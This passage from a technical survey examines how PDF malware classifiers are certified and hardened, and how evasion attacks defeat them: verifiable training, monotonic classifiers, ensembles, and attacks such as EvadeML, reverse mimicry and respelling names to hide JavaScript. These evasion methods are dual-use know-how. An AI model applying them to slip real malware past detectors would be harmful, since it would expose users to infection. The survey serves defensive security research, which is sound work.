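A file counts as verified for a property only if the proof succeeds for all of its intervals. Property B requires 42 intervals per file, one for each branch the attacker might choose, for a total of 143,472 across the 3,416 files in the table. Property D also requires 42, one for each branch the attacker might leave alone. Property E needs only one, because the attacker has no branch to choose. Property A has about 4.6 per file, because the attacker can delete only from branches that exist, so the typical malicious file in this collection is evidently a small tree.

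### Bounding the output of a network

Interval analysis calculates how low the network's score can go when each input varies within its interval. If even the lowest score means "malicious", this proves the verdict for every combination of input values.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [0, 1]. It has two hidden units that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

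h1 = ReLU(2 − x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

score = h1 + h2 − 1

A positive score means malicious. The simplest kind of interval analysis works through the network one unit at a time:

1. The expression 2 − x1 − x2 is smallest when both inputs are 1 and largest when both are 0, so h1 lies in [0, 2].
2. The expression x1 + x2 is smallest when both inputs are 0 and largest when both are 1, so h2 also lies in [0, 2].
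3. Adding the two intervals and subtracting 1 puts the score in [−1, 3].

Because this range includes negative numbers, the analysis cannot rule out a benign verdict. But a score of −1 would require h1 and h2 to both be 0. This is impossible, because h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and h2 is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Plain interval analysis misses this because it does not track, from one step to the next, that the two hidden units share their inputs.

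Symbolic interval analysis, the method Chen and colleagues used, keeps the formulas. Neither 2 − x1 − x2 nor x1 + x2 can be negative here, so ReLU changes nothing and the score is

(2 − x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 1 = 1

The inputs cancel out. The score is exactly 1 for every permitted input, which proves the malicious verdict.

In a real network, the number going into a ReLU unit is often negative for some inputs and positive for others, so no single linear formula describes the output. The analysis then encloses the output between two straight lines. For example, if a number z can range from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the lines allow anything up to 0.5. The calculated range therefore contains every score the network can produce, plus some it cannot.

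If the proof succeeds, no permitted change can flip the verdict, but if it fails, an evasive version of the file may exist or the calculated range may just be too wide. VRA is therefore a lower bound on the share of files that are robust to the specified changes. The intervals also include fractions such as 0.4, which no actual file can have as a feature value, and including them can only lower VRA.

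### Training for the worst case

An ordinary network trained on PDF malware gives the analysis little to prove, at least for insertions. Chen and colleagues changed the training so that it minimizes the sum of two losses:

total loss = L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x̃)), taken over all x̃ in D(x)

Here L is the same kind of loss as in the retraining game, x is the feature vector of a training file, y is its correct label and f is the network. The set D(x) contains every vector that the property allows the attacker to produce from x. The left-hand term rewards accuracy on the original file, and the right-hand term penalizes the worst result the attacker could cause. The two terms have equal weight.

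There are too many vectors to compute the maximum exactly. Adversarial retraining estimates it by attacking the network, which gives too low a value whenever the attack misses the best evasion. Verifiable training uses the interval analysis to calculate an upper bound on the maximum, so reducing the bound also limits the maximum itself. In the tiny network above, plain intervals would make training penalize a score of −1 that can never occur, so a tighter analysis also gives training a better target.

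The worst-case term applies only to malicious files, while benign files contribute only the ordinary loss. To train one network for several properties, Chen and colleagues shuffled small batches of ordinary examples together with batches for each property.

The researchers used the Contagio files described earlier, training on 6,896 malicious and 6,296 benign PDFs and testing on 3,448 malicious and 2,698 benign ones. Each network takes 3,514 path features as input, has two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units each, and was trained for 20 passes through the data. They chose neural networks because methods for verifiable training already existed for them, whereas training a random forest to be robust requires adjusting its trees manually.

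### How many files the proof covers

The table gives the VRA of eleven models for each property. Models labeled "Robust" were verifiably trained for the properties in their names. The adversarially retrained network, the ensemble and the monotonic classifier are comparison models.

| Model | FPR | Training time (minutes) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | under 1 | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
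| Adversarially retrained A+B | 0.15% | 7 | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% | 0% |
| Ensemble A+B | 0.26% | 2 | 97.22% | 99.97% | 7.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78% | 1 | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| Robust A | 0.33% | 11 | 99.77% | 0% | 89.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust B | 0.59% | 102 | 46.43% | 99.77% | 1.26% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust C | 1.04% | 25 | 99.94% | 0% | 99.77% | 0% | 0% |
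| Robust D | 2.30% | 104 | 18.00% | 92.21% | 9.84% | 99.91% | 99.91% |
| Robust E | 1.93% | 6 | 62.68% | 91.86% | 6.12% | 99.21% | 99.21% |
| Robust A+B | 0.56% | 84 | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89% | 84 | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.96% | 88.99% |

Chen and colleagues present Robust A+B as their main result. Its average VRA over properties A, B and C is 92.27%. The ordinary network already withstood most single-branch deletions, so the biggest gain was on property B, where VRA rose from 0% to 91.86%. On property C, it rose from about half the files to 85.28%, although Robust A+B was not trained against deletions in two branches. No file was proved robust against unrestricted insertions, or even against insertions in all branches but one.

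With these guarantees, the false positive rate rose from 0.07% to 0.56%, or from about 2 to about 15 of the 2,698 benign test files. Training took 84 minutes on a desktop computer with one graphics card, while retraining SL2013 on real evasive files took about six days.

The paper gives the number of files behind these percentages as 3,416 in some places and 3,461 in others. The smaller number must be right, because the test set had only 3,448 malicious files and property E has 3,416 intervals, one per file. Also, 91.86% is 3,138 files out of 3,416, while no whole number of files out of 3,461 gives that percentage. The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives 99.68% as the result for insertion, when the table shows it as the result for deletion in one branch.

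### Why one property can weaken another

Training Robust B for insertions raised its VRA for property B to 99.77%, but its VRA for property A fell to 46.43%, about half that of the ordinary network. Its VRA for deletions in two branches fell from 49.82% to 1.26%.

A network can flag a file because it contains paths typical of malware, or because it lacks paths typical of benign documents. An attacker can insert the missing benign paths, so training against insertions pushes the network to depend on malware paths, which an attacker can then delete. The ordinary network apparently relied more on the absence of benign paths, which would explain why it did so well on deletions and failed completely on insertions. This also fits the earlier finding that malicious files in such collections contain little besides the payload.

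Training for one property tends to improve robustness for others of the same kind. Robust A was trained only for deletions in one branch, but its VRA for deletions in two branches is 89.43%, far above that of the ordinary network. Training for insertions and deletions together avoids most of the conflict between them at small distances, as the results for Robust A+B show.

An attacker who could insert and delete without limit could give a malicious file the same features as any benign document, so only a classifier that calls every document malicious could withstand this. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the distances small. The false positive rates in the table mostly rise with distance, as expected. They are higher for C than for A, and much higher for D and E than for B. Robust A+B+E has some protection under all five properties, but its false positive rate is more than three times that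 of Robust A+B.

### When an attack finds nothing and the proof still fails

Chen and colleagues also attacked the networks within the limits of each property. The result is the estimated robust accuracy (ERA), the share of files that keep the correct verdict under a particular attack. This attack works in feature space and has full access to the network. For property B, it goes through these steps:

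1. Choose one of the 42 branches.
2. Use the gradient to find the path in that branch whose addition should do most to make the file look benign. Set that feature to 1.
3. Repeat until the network calls the file benign or every feature in the branch is 1.
4. If no evasive version has turned up, try another branch.

The attack for the other properties is similar. The table compares its results with the VRA for properties B and E.

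| Model | B: proved (VRA) | B: survived the attack (ERA) | E: proved (VRA) | E: survived the attack (ERA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially retrained B | 0% | 9.57% | 0% | 14.58% |
| Adversarially retrained A+B | 0% | 84.6% | 0% | 94.7% |
| Robust A+B | 91.86% | 99.97% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust A+B+E | 99.00% | 99.91% | 88.99% | 99.21% |

The adversarially retrained A+B network kept the correct verdict on 84.6% of files, but the proof succeeded for none of them. The only insertions in its training were of entire branches, each represented by the vector in which every feature was 1. The training did not directly cover the enormous number of partial insertions, and correct verdicts on full branches do not prove that the network will classify partial ones correctly.

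This network is robust to property B on between 0% and 84.6% of files. The lower limit may be too pessimistic, because the network was not trained to be easy to analyze. The upper limit comes from a greedy attack that adds one path at a time and never undoes an addition, so it may be too high.

The results for property E show that the attack misses evasive versions. Property E allows every insertion that property B allows, so any file with an evasive version under B also has one under E. Yet the attack succeeded on 15.4% of files under B and only 5.3% under E. For at least 10% of files, or about 345, it therefore found an evasive version under B but missed one under E.

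The table also understates Robust E's robustness to property B. It lists 91.86%, but a proof for E also covers every change under B, so Robust E must be robust to B on at least 99.21% of files. Either the analysis produced wider ranges for the smaller sets of changes, or Chen and colleagues computed the two columns somewhat differently. The 91.86% for Robust A+B may also be too low, but its VRA for E is zero, which gives no better lower limit.

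The uncertainty about property B is much smaller for Robust A+B. The proof covers 3,138 files, and the attack defeated the network on about one of the remaining 278. The network missed about one malicious test file even without an attack, so the attack may not have caused any additional misses. The network's zeros for property E reflect a real weakness in how it handles feature vectors, because the attack succeeded on every file. A better proof method could not remove that weakness.

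### Monotonic classifiers

Some classifiers guarantee resistance to insertion by their design, so nobody has to analyze each file. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, developed one for Windows programs. A classifier f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x. Increasing a feature can therefore never make a file look less malicious. If the attacker can only increase features, a file that the classifier detects stays detected, whatever the attacker adds and however much the attacker knows.

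The guarantee requires features that are hard to decrease. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features and kept 8, some only in part. They kept imported functions, for example, because an attacker can easily add an unused import, but removing a needed one may break the program. Some features had to be inverted. An attacker can strip Microsoft's signature from a program but can't add one to malware, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing.

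On more than a million programs, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier. Incer and colleagues call the difference the cost of security. The ordinary classifier also had about twice as many features, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from monotonicity.

They recovered most of the loss by calling a program malicious if either classifier did. One such combination detected 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier detected 56% of the malware, and an attacker could not make it miss those programs by adding features, but the other 17% had no such protection.

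Chen and colleagues trained monotonic classifiers on PDF paths, using ensembles of 10 to 2,000 small decision trees. With 100 trees or more, the VRA for all three insertion properties was about 99%. This slightly understates the guarantee, because they used overall accuracy as the VRA, and overall accuracy also counts mistakes on benign files. The accuracy and FPR of the 100-tree version imply that it missed about 11 of 3,448 malicious files, so its insertion guarantee covers about 99.7% of the malicious files.

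The monotonic classifier is vulnerable to deletions. Because it is monotonic, no deletion within a branch is worse than removing the whole branch, so testing one full deletion per branch is enough. For more than 90% of the malicious files, removing some branch changed the verdict to benign, and for deletions in two branches the verified robust accuracy (VRA) was zero. The assumption that features are hard to decrease suits imported functions better than structural paths, because PDF attackers can easily delete some paths, such as the one to the /Length entry.

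But some of these failures are harmless, because deleting the exploit leaves a benign document that the classifier should label benign. VRA still counts this as a failure because the property covers every deletion, whether or not the malware survives. The low figures therefore show that the monotonic classifier cannot guarantee a malicious verdict after deletions, but they don't measure how often an attacker could evade it with a working malicious file.

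*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one if its features are first suitably transformed. On this view, deletions cause trouble because the features are raw paths, many of which attackers can both add and remove. The paper also introduces ERDALT, a method that learns a feature transformation together with a monotonic classifier.

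### Ensembles that delete or separate branches

Chen and colleagues built two ensembles as further comparisons. Ensemble A+B deletes each top-level branch in turn, runs an ordinary network on each reduced version, and calls the PDF malicious if the network flags any of them. If an attacker adds a new branch to a malicious PDF, one of the reduced versions lacks that branch and is identical to the original malware, so the ensemble catches the attack as long as the network recognizes the original.

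The reasoning is less complete if the attacker extends an existing branch. Deleting /Pages removes the original pages along with the inserted ones, so the network must recognize the malware from its other branches. Chen and colleagues trained the network on files with a missing branch, which should help, but they did not run the interval analysis for property B. The 99.97% they give for the ensemble is its detection rate on unmodified malware, so it depends on the design working for both kinds of insertion.

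Ensemble A+B does well on deletions in one branch but badly on deletions in two, where its verified robust accuracy (VRA) is 7.43%. The typical malicious file has only four or five branches, so after the attacker deletes two and the ensemble deletes another, the network may have very little left to classify.

Ensemble D instead gives each branch to the network separately and calls the PDF malicious if any branch looks malicious. Adding branches should then have no effect on how the network classifies the one that contains the exploit. Ensemble D is as accurate as the ordinary network on ordinary files, but its VRA is zero for all five properties. The attacker can choose which branches to change, including the malicious one, and can add benign material to it. The network had learned to recognize particular malicious branches, but was not guaranteed to recognize altered ones.

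Neither design matches Robust A+B across properties A, B and C. Ensemble A+B comes closest. It does better than Robust A+B on insertions in one branch, trains in two minutes and has less than half the FPR. On these figures, it would be the more attractive choice if attackers could delete from only one branch.

### What a certificate covers

Certificates for properties A and B do not guarantee robustness to an attacker who combines deletions and insertions. Property A covers deletions from the original file, and property B covers insertions into it. If the attacker deletes something first, the insertion starts from a different file, for which the proof may fail. Replacing or moving an object requires both a deletion and an insertion. Chen and colleagues regard insertion and deletion as building blocks for these edits and did not define separate properties for them. A network that is robust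 to insertions and deletions separately may be harder to evade with combinations, but only an attack can test this.

The starting point must also be a malicious file that the network detects. Reverse mimicry starts from a benign document, so none of the five properties covers it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a similar property for benign files, which would guarantee the verdict on those files or limit how it can change under small edits.

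Even in ordinary attacks on malware, the defender receives only the altered file. A certificate for the original guarantees that the altered version would be detected, but a benign verdict on an incoming document carries no guarantee. VRA estimates the share of unaltered malware that has such a certificate, and the estimate depends on new malware resembling the Contagio test files.

The guarantee also assumes that the parser reads the document correctly. Chen and colleagues could not parse 32 of the 3,448 malicious test files and excluded them from their VRA. Counting these files as unproved would lower Robust A+B's VRA for property B from 91.86% to 91.0%. The difference is small, but PDF readers often accept files that violate the format's specification, so an attacker may be able to produce documents that a reader opens and the parser misreads.

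A single edit can also count as more than one unit of distance. The tree keeps only the shortest route to each object, so a new branch that refers to an existing object may change that object's path in another branch. The original and edited trees then differ in two branches, so a certificate for distance one no longer applies.

The network's input features include only paths that occurred in the training files. Adding any other path leaves the features unchanged, so it cannot change the verdict. Moving an exploit to such a path has the same effect on the features as deleting it, so property A may cover the change, provided that everything removed was in one branch and nothing else changed.

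Within these limits, the properties also cover changes that an attacker could not use. Property B includes inserting /Root/Names/JavaScript/Names/JS without the /S entry that the script needs in order to run, and property A includes deleting the exploit. Simulated retraining without conserved features had also labeled such harmless vectors malicious, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues accept this labeling as long as the false positive rate stays low, and the small subtree distance keeps most of these vectors away from real benign documents.

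### Later certified defenses

Research on certified malware detection has since moved mostly to executables and to randomized smoothing, in which the classifier takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of a file. If the majority is large enough, a limited change to the original file cannot reverse it. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply this method to Windows programs. They make 50 copies of each feature vector, blank a fifth of the feature groups in each copy and add noise to some of the remaining features. The certificate is based on a statistical estimate from those votes, whereas Chen and colleagues' interval analysis needs no sampling.

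Giri and colleagues' comparison of earlier work includes one certified PDF detector, from Gao and Yan's *CertRob* (2024), which also uses randomized smoothing. According to Giri and colleagues, it restricts the smoothing with constraints on the features and sets priorities using Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a result. It is meant to withstand both feature-space attacks and changes to real files.

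The other certified malware detectors in the comparison work on executables. *DRSM* (2023), for instance, limits the influence of any contiguous block of altered bytes by giving the classifier only one window of the program at a time. *RS-Del* (2023) uses random deletion to certify sequence classifiers against a limited number of edits. These limits suit PDFs only if they are large, because an attacker can insert thousands of objects under /Root/Pages and the file will still be at subtree distance one from the original.

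## Attackers outside the guarantee and attackers who know the defense

A certificate for Robust A+B, Chen and colleagues' main verifiably trained network, covers either deletions or insertions within one top-level branch. Real attackers can change as many branches as they like, and those who have read the published work know where the guarantee ends. Maiorca and colleagues argue that developers should design malware detectors to withstand attacks tailored to those detectors, a principle known as security by design. Attacks that predate a defense cannot test whether it meets this standard, because their creators had no reason to look for its particular weaknesses.

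An attack may change more than a proof covers or exploit knowledge of how the defense works, and it can do one without the other. An attacker with every weight of a network can still run a standard attack that ignores how the network was trained. Another attacker may lack the weights but know that the training covered changes in a single branch, and so spread the edits over several.

Chen and colleagues ran five attacks with no limit on subtree distance. Two have full access to the model and change only feature values. The other three produce real PDFs: an improved version of EvadeML, a form of reverse mimicry, and a version of EvadeML redesigned around the defense.

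### Attacks on the feature vectors

The unrestricted gradient attack adds and removes structural paths anywhere in the tree, using the network's gradient to move its output toward a benign verdict. Chen and colleagues ran it on the 3,416 malicious test files for up to 200,000 steps. It evaded the ordinary network on every file with at most 19 feature changes. Robust A+B detected 252 of the files (7.38%), the most of any network tested. The adversarially retrained A+B network detected 0.32%. Robust A+B+E detected none, although the attack needed up to 68 changes to evade it on every file.

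An attacker who may change any feature can turn a malicious file's vector into that of a benign document, and Robust A+B accepts more than 99% of benign documents. An evasive vector therefore exists for each of the 252 files, but the attack failed to find it, so the 7.38% isn't the share of files that are safe from such an attacker. The figure for Robust A+B stopped falling after 60 steps, so the many further steps added little. Most of the other files needed few changes to evade detection, since the network's detection rate was only 10.54% with 15 features changed.

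Monotonic classifiers consist of decision trees, which have no slope for an attack to follow, so Chen and colleagues used an existing attack that treats evasion as a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns represent which branching conditions hold and which leaf the file reaches in each tree. The constraints require these choices to be consistent and the final verdict to be benign. A solver then looks for the vector that satisfies the constraints with the smallest L0 distance from the original file.

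The attack found evasive vectors for all 3,416 files against all four monotonic classifiers. Against the classifier with 10 trees, deleting two features was enough for 10% of the files, and six changes were enough for all of them. With 100 trees, the attack needed up to 15 changes, and adding more trees beyond that did not help.

Chen and colleagues conclude that Robust A+B is more robust than the monotonic classifiers because it still detected 10.54% of files at 15 changes, while the monotonic classifiers detected none. However, the solver used against the monotonic classifiers minimizes the number of changes, while the greedy gradient attack used against the Robust A+B network may make more changes than necessary or miss an evasion. A more exact attack on the network could narrow or close the gap.

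### Turning the vectors into files

Chen and colleagues next tried to build PDFs from the evasive vectors, using the 495 malicious files whose network behavior Cuckoo could recognize. They deleted the object for each path a vector had lost. For each path it had gained, they inserted a matching object from a benign document, choosing the one with the fewest children to limit side effects. The table shows how often the attack failed at each stage, with the integer-programming attack used on the monotonic classifier and the gradient attack on the networks.

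| Model | Vectors still detected | Rebuilt files detected (of 495) | Cases without a working evasive file (of 495) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 141 | 489 |
| Robust C | 0% | 29 | 369 |
| Robust A+B | 7.38% | 494 | 495 |
| Robust A+B+E | 0% | 201 | 435 |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 0% | 0 | 495 |

Every file built to evade the 100-tree monotonic classifier did evade it, but none was still malicious. Adding paths to a file never helps it evade a monotonic classifier, so the smallest change that evades it is to delete whatever looks most suspicious, and the solver always deleted the exploit. An integer program can include further conditions, such as keeping the conserved paths, but Chen and colleagues do not report a run with such conditions.

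The attack on Robust A+B failed at an earlier stage. The network detected 494 of the 495 rebuilt files, so at most one could have been a successful evasion. Building a real document probably added paths that were not in the vector or kept some that the attack had removed from it, and these differences were enough for the network to classify the files as malicious again.

The right-hand column is a poor guide to which classifier is strongest. The attack used there stops nearly all of its own malware from working, so the results are weak evidence of how a classifier would fare against a competent attacker. The ordinary network does better in that column than Robust A+B+E, yet a search that works on real files evaded the ordinary network every time.

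Chen and colleagues nevertheless consider robustness to feature-space attacks as important as robustness to real ones, citing Tong and colleagues' finding that robustness to feature-space attacks can carry over to real attacks. But for classifiers that use structural paths, as all of Chen and colleagues' models do, it carried over only partly unless the simulated attack held conserved features fixed. The gradient and integer-programming attacks did not have to hold these features fixed.

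### An evolutionary search with repeated rounds

EvadeML avoids the problem of broken files by checking every candidate in a sandbox as it searches. Chen and colleagues improved it by selecting insertions that would change features the networks used, because many of the original insertions changed none. They also kept a more varied pool of candidates so that the search would be less likely to get stuck in one unpromising direction.

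The attack started from the 500 files that Xu and colleagues had selected, of which 495 still showed recognizable behavior. Chen and colleagues went through them in repeated rounds of up to 20 generations per file, and kept going until they had evaded the classifier on all of them. This worked against four models:

| Model | Fewest features changed for any file | Changes needed to evade on every file | Edits needed to evade on every file |
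|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49 | 133 | 2 |
| Adversarially retrained A+B | 39 | 252 | 6 |
| Ensemble A+B | 134 | 300 | 7 |
| Robust A+B | 159 | 475 | 43 |

An edit here is one insertion, deletion or replacement of an object. A single edit evaded the ordinary network on 99.6% of the files. The proofs for Robust A+B rule out most evasions by one insertion or one deletion, so the attacker usually has to combine several edits. Fifteen edits were enough to evade Robust A+B on 63% of the files, and 43 were enough for all of them. Verifiable training made evasion harder even for an attacker the proofs do not restrict.

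After retraining on real evasive files, SL2013 withstood EvadeML on 96% of its test files, but it faced an easier test than the one behind Robust A+B's 0%. The two figures therefore do not show that Robust A+B is weaker. Tong and colleagues stopped after 20 generations for each file, while Chen and colleagues used an improved attack and kept returning to the files that had resisted. SL2013 might have lost many more files under the same testing, and Robust A+B might have withstood attack on many files under a limit of 20 generations.

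The improved EvadeML did not work well against the 100-tree monotonic classifier or Robust A+B+E. The search found that deletions lowered the scores, but it sometimes deleted the exploit too. Chen and colleagues concluded that these two models needed an attack designed for them.

### Payloads moved into a benign document

Chen and colleagues also tested reverse mimicry, which falls outside all five robustness properties. They took payloads from their malicious files and inserted each into a benign file. This produced 250 documents that remained malicious. Some of the others failed because the payload depended on objects left behind in the original file.

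The ordinary network, the adversarially retrained A+B network, Ensemble A+B and Robust A+B detected none of the 250 files. The monotonic classifier with 100 trees detected 48.8%, and Robust A+B+E detected 50.8%. The difference is five files, and the 95% confidence intervals, about 43% to 55% and 45% to 57%, largely overlap, but Chen and colleagues present the difference as an advantage for their network.

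The two models that detected about half the files were both trained to keep a malicious verdict whatever an attacker adds to the file, which explains the result fairly well. A payload placed in a benign document can be described as the original malware with most of its contents removed and a lot of benign material added. A classifier that withstands unlimited additions should still recognize it if enough of the paths that indicate malware remain. Robust A+B was trained to withstand additions in only one branch, and a whole benign document adds material to several.

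The monotonic classifier and Robust A+B+E may also have done better because they flag more documents in general. Their false positive rates are 1.78% and 1.89%, compared with 0.56% for Robust A+B. All 250 payloads went into one benign document, and a different document that already looked more or less malicious could have moved all the scores up or down. The reverse mimicry files that Tong and colleagues used instead had one script in many benign documents, so the detection rates in the two studies are not comparable.

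### Attacks designed around each model

Chen and colleagues then changed the evolutionary attack to suit each of the three strongest models.

A monotonic classifier guarantees only that additions cannot help the attacker. The adaptive attack therefore combines deletions with moving the exploit to another place in the document where it can still run. Each move replaces a path that the classifier scores as suspicious with one it scores as less suspicious. A single move evaded the 100-tree classifier on about 70% of the files. With more edits, the attack evaded it on every file, needing at most 10 feature changes per file.

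The attack designed with knowledge of Robust A+B spreads its insertions and deletions over different branches, because the classifier's training covered only one branch at a time. The version designed without that knowledge had already evaded Robust A+B with every file, so the new attack could not raise the success rate, but it lowered the median number of edits from 11 to 8. It changed at least 263 features in every evasive file it produced.

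Chen and colleagues did not use moves against Robust A+B because they considered them already covered by the insertion and deletion properties. But a move combines a deletion with an insertion, and the certificates don't extend to that combination, so moves might still have helped the attacker.

Against Robust A+B+E, Chen and colleagues combined moves with scattered edits. After three weeks, the attack had evaded the network on 56% of the files, and it made no further progress on the other 44% (about 218). They attribute this to premature convergence, meaning the candidates had become too similar for the search to find anything new, and write that the attack would need further improvement.

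None of the five attacks both had full access to the model and required the file to keep working. The gradient and integer-programming attackers knew every detail of the model but broke most of their files. The adaptive attackers produced working files and knew about the defense, but had to rely on the model's scores. An attacker who used the weights to guide edits to real files would probably do better than either group.

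### When a search stalls

When a search stops finding evasive files, either none remain or the search cannot find them, and the result looks the same in both cases. In the same study, the gradient attack on Robust A+B stalled after 60 steps at 7.38%, although evasive vectors must have existed for the remaining files. The standard evolutionary attack had little success against the monotonic classifier, but adding one new kind of edit defeated it completely. Testing with only the standard attack would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

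The proof for unlimited insertion also gives some reason to think that Robust A+B+E is hard to evade. It succeeded on 88.99% of the malicious test files. Additions alone can't evade the network on those files, so an attacker has to remove or move something, which risks breaking the exploit. The stall is therefore more plausibly a sign of real difficulty than it would be for a classifier with no such proof, but the proof doesn't show how many of the 218 files have a working evasive version.

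Several different searches that all failed on the same files would be stronger evidence. If a new search with a different random start succeeded on many of the 218 files, then the first search stalled mostly by chance. Chen and colleagues report only one figure for this attack, so readers can't tell how much the result would vary. The 44% is best read as an upper estimate of the network's robustness, because a better attack could only lower it.

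The result gives some idea of the effort evasion takes, since three weeks of searching on a desktop computer with 32 virtual machines did not produce an evasive version of every file. But most attackers don't need every file to evade a classifier, and the same search had succeeded on more than half of the files.

### What the number of changed features measures

Chen and colleagues use L0 distance as one measure of how hard a classifier is to evade. In their main comparison, evading Robust A+B took up to 3.6 times as many feature changes as evading the ordinary network (475 versus 133).

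An attacker who edits real files can change many features with one edit, so changing more features can be easier than changing fewer. The gradient attack, which can change features one by one, needed at most 19 changes to evade the ordinary network. The evolutionary attack changed at least 49 features, but for nearly every file it did so with a single edit, because inserting one benign object adds all the paths below it to the document.

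The adaptive attack on Robust A+B shows the same problem. When the attacker knew the defense, the median number of edits fell from 11 to 8, which suggests that the knowledge helped. The median L0 distance rose from 228 to 289, which would suggest that evasion became harder. But spreading edits over many branches touches more paths, so a successful adaptation can look like a failure when measured by L0 distance.

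L0 distance is most informative when the same attack is run against different models, because it then shows roughly how much a file must change before the verdict changes. It is less useful when the attacks differ, as they did for the 10 changes that defeated the monotonic classifier and the 263 or more against Robust A+B. The first attack moved a small exploit, while the second inserted and deleted objects throughout the document.

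The number of edits is a closer measure of the attacker's effort, and it shows a much wider gap between Robust A+B and the ordinary network, at 43 edits to 2. It is still imperfect, because software makes the edits and can make 43 almost as easily as 2. Most of the effort goes into finding a sequence that works, which takes computing time, sandbox runs and queries to the classifier. Chen and colleagues give only a range of times for this, from three days to two weeks for each of the four defeated models. Even two weeks for 495 files averages about 41 minutes per file.

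An attacker can also reuse edits that a search has found. In Evans's experiments, one sequence of edits evaded SL2013 on 198 of 500 files, so later successes may take less effort than the first. A defender would learn more from the number of queries and hours needed to produce one evasive file, and from how often the same edits work on another. Neither study reports these figures for the hardened classifiers.

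### An attack on conserved features

Tong and colleagues designed an attack against classifiers that depend on conserved features. The attack leaves those features in the document, because the exploit needs them, but hides them from the classifier.

The attack relies on a flaw in Mimicus, the software that Tong and colleagues used to extract PDFrate's features. The PDF format allows more than one spelling of the same name. PDF readers treat the spellings as equivalent, but Mimicus recognizes only the usual one. Tong and colleagues respelled seven names, including those that mark JavaScript. The exploit still ran, but Mimicus recorded the names as absent in the corresponding features.

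Binary PDFrate detected none of the altered files when it used only its four conserved features. Real-valued PDFrate detected 30% after retraining on EvadeML's files. Both versions detected every file after retraining on simulated changes, and the binary version detected 98% when it was retrained with conserved features held fixed.

The collapse to 0% shows that a feature can pass every test for being conserved and still be easy to change. The exploit needs certain objects, but the classifier uses only what its software reports about them. Tong and colleagues identified conserved features by deleting and replacing objects, and no deletion would have revealed that a different spelling can hide an object from that software.

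Tong and colleagues consider the 98% remarkable because the retrained classifier held up after losing the features its training had relied on. It could still use the other 131 features. The altered files may also have looked unusual. Some of the respelled names, such as /Type and /Length, occur in almost every PDF, so a file that seems to lack them differs from ordinary benign files.

However, Tong and colleagues aimed the respelling attack at the classifier that used only conserved features. They applied the same respelling to every file and did not search for further changes that would also evade the retrained classifier. For the retrained classifier, the test resembles the transfer tests with attacks absent from training more than an adaptive attack. A determined attacker could respell the names and then run EvadeML or Mimicry+ on the result. The search would then not have to leave the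 JavaScript features visible, and those features were held fixed on the assumption that it would.

A simple fix is to convert every name to its usual spelling before counting anything, which would stop the attack without changing the classifier. A PDF reader and a feature extractor may still interpret the same file differently in other ways, a broader problem that also affects proofs about structural paths.

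### Attacks on an ensemble that can answer "uncertain"

Mutual agreement analysis has had less testing of this kind than either retraining or verifiable training. Smutz and Stavrou acknowledge that it cannot identify strong mimicry, in which the votes on a malicious file resemble those on a benign one. An adaptive attacker would try to produce such files by continuing to edit after the score dropped below 50%, until it fell below the uncertain band. None of the PDF studies discussed so far includes an attack designed to do this, although one may have appeared elsewhere. Devos and colleagues' attacks on tree ensembles aimed for confident errors, but they used no PDFs.

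The closest test on PDFs is in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, the 2017 paper that introduced EvadeHC. The researchers made PDFrate harder to evade by lowering the score at which it calls a file malicious. They do not mention mutual agreement analysis, but the two defenses pose the same problem for an attacker who wants a benign verdict. A score threshold of 0.35 corresponds to an agreement threshold of 2 × |0.35 − 0.5|, or 0.3, because a file must score below about 35% to pass under either defense.

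EvadeHC had evaded PDFrate with all 500 starting files at the usual threshold of 0.5. The researchers allowed at most 2,500 classifier queries per file for the lower thresholds. The table compares the results with Smutz and Stavrou's replay of 100 full-knowledge mimicry files against the University version of PDFrate.

| Agreement threshold | Score needed to pass as benign | Mimicry files that passed in the replay | EvadeHC's success rate |
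|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below about 45% | 69% | 100% |
| 0.2 | Below about 40% | 31% | 68% |
| 0.3 | Below about 35% | 12% | 35% |
| 0.5 | Below about 25% | 7% | Not tested |

EvadeHC did much better than the replayed files at all three thresholds where both have results. Part of the reason is surely that it searched until its files scored below the threshold in use, while the mimicry files were finished before anyone set a threshold. But EvadeHC can also delete and replace objects, which Mimicus cannot, and it attacked a different copy of PDFrate, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from aiming at the threshold.

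Lowering the threshold made evasion harder. EvadeHC's success rate was still 100% at 0.45, but it fell by about 33 percentage points with each further reduction of 0.05, and the researchers suggest investigating stricter thresholds as a defense. The limit of 2,500 queries produced part of this decline, so it is risky to extrapolate the trend to almost no successful attacks at 0.25, the lower edge of the band that Smutz and Stavrou normally use. At the usual threshold, EvadeHC had needed at most 494 queries for most files and 786 for the hardest. With 10,000 queries, it might have succeeded on the files it failed to get below 0.35.

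The choice of attack also mattered more as the threshold fell. At a threshold of 0.45, EvadeHC and a version of EvadeML that did not reuse earlier edit sequences both succeeded every time. At 0.35, EvadeHC succeeded 35% of the time, EvadeML 26%, and a simpler random search 5%. A defender who had tested only the random search would have thought the stricter threshold almost impossible to evade.

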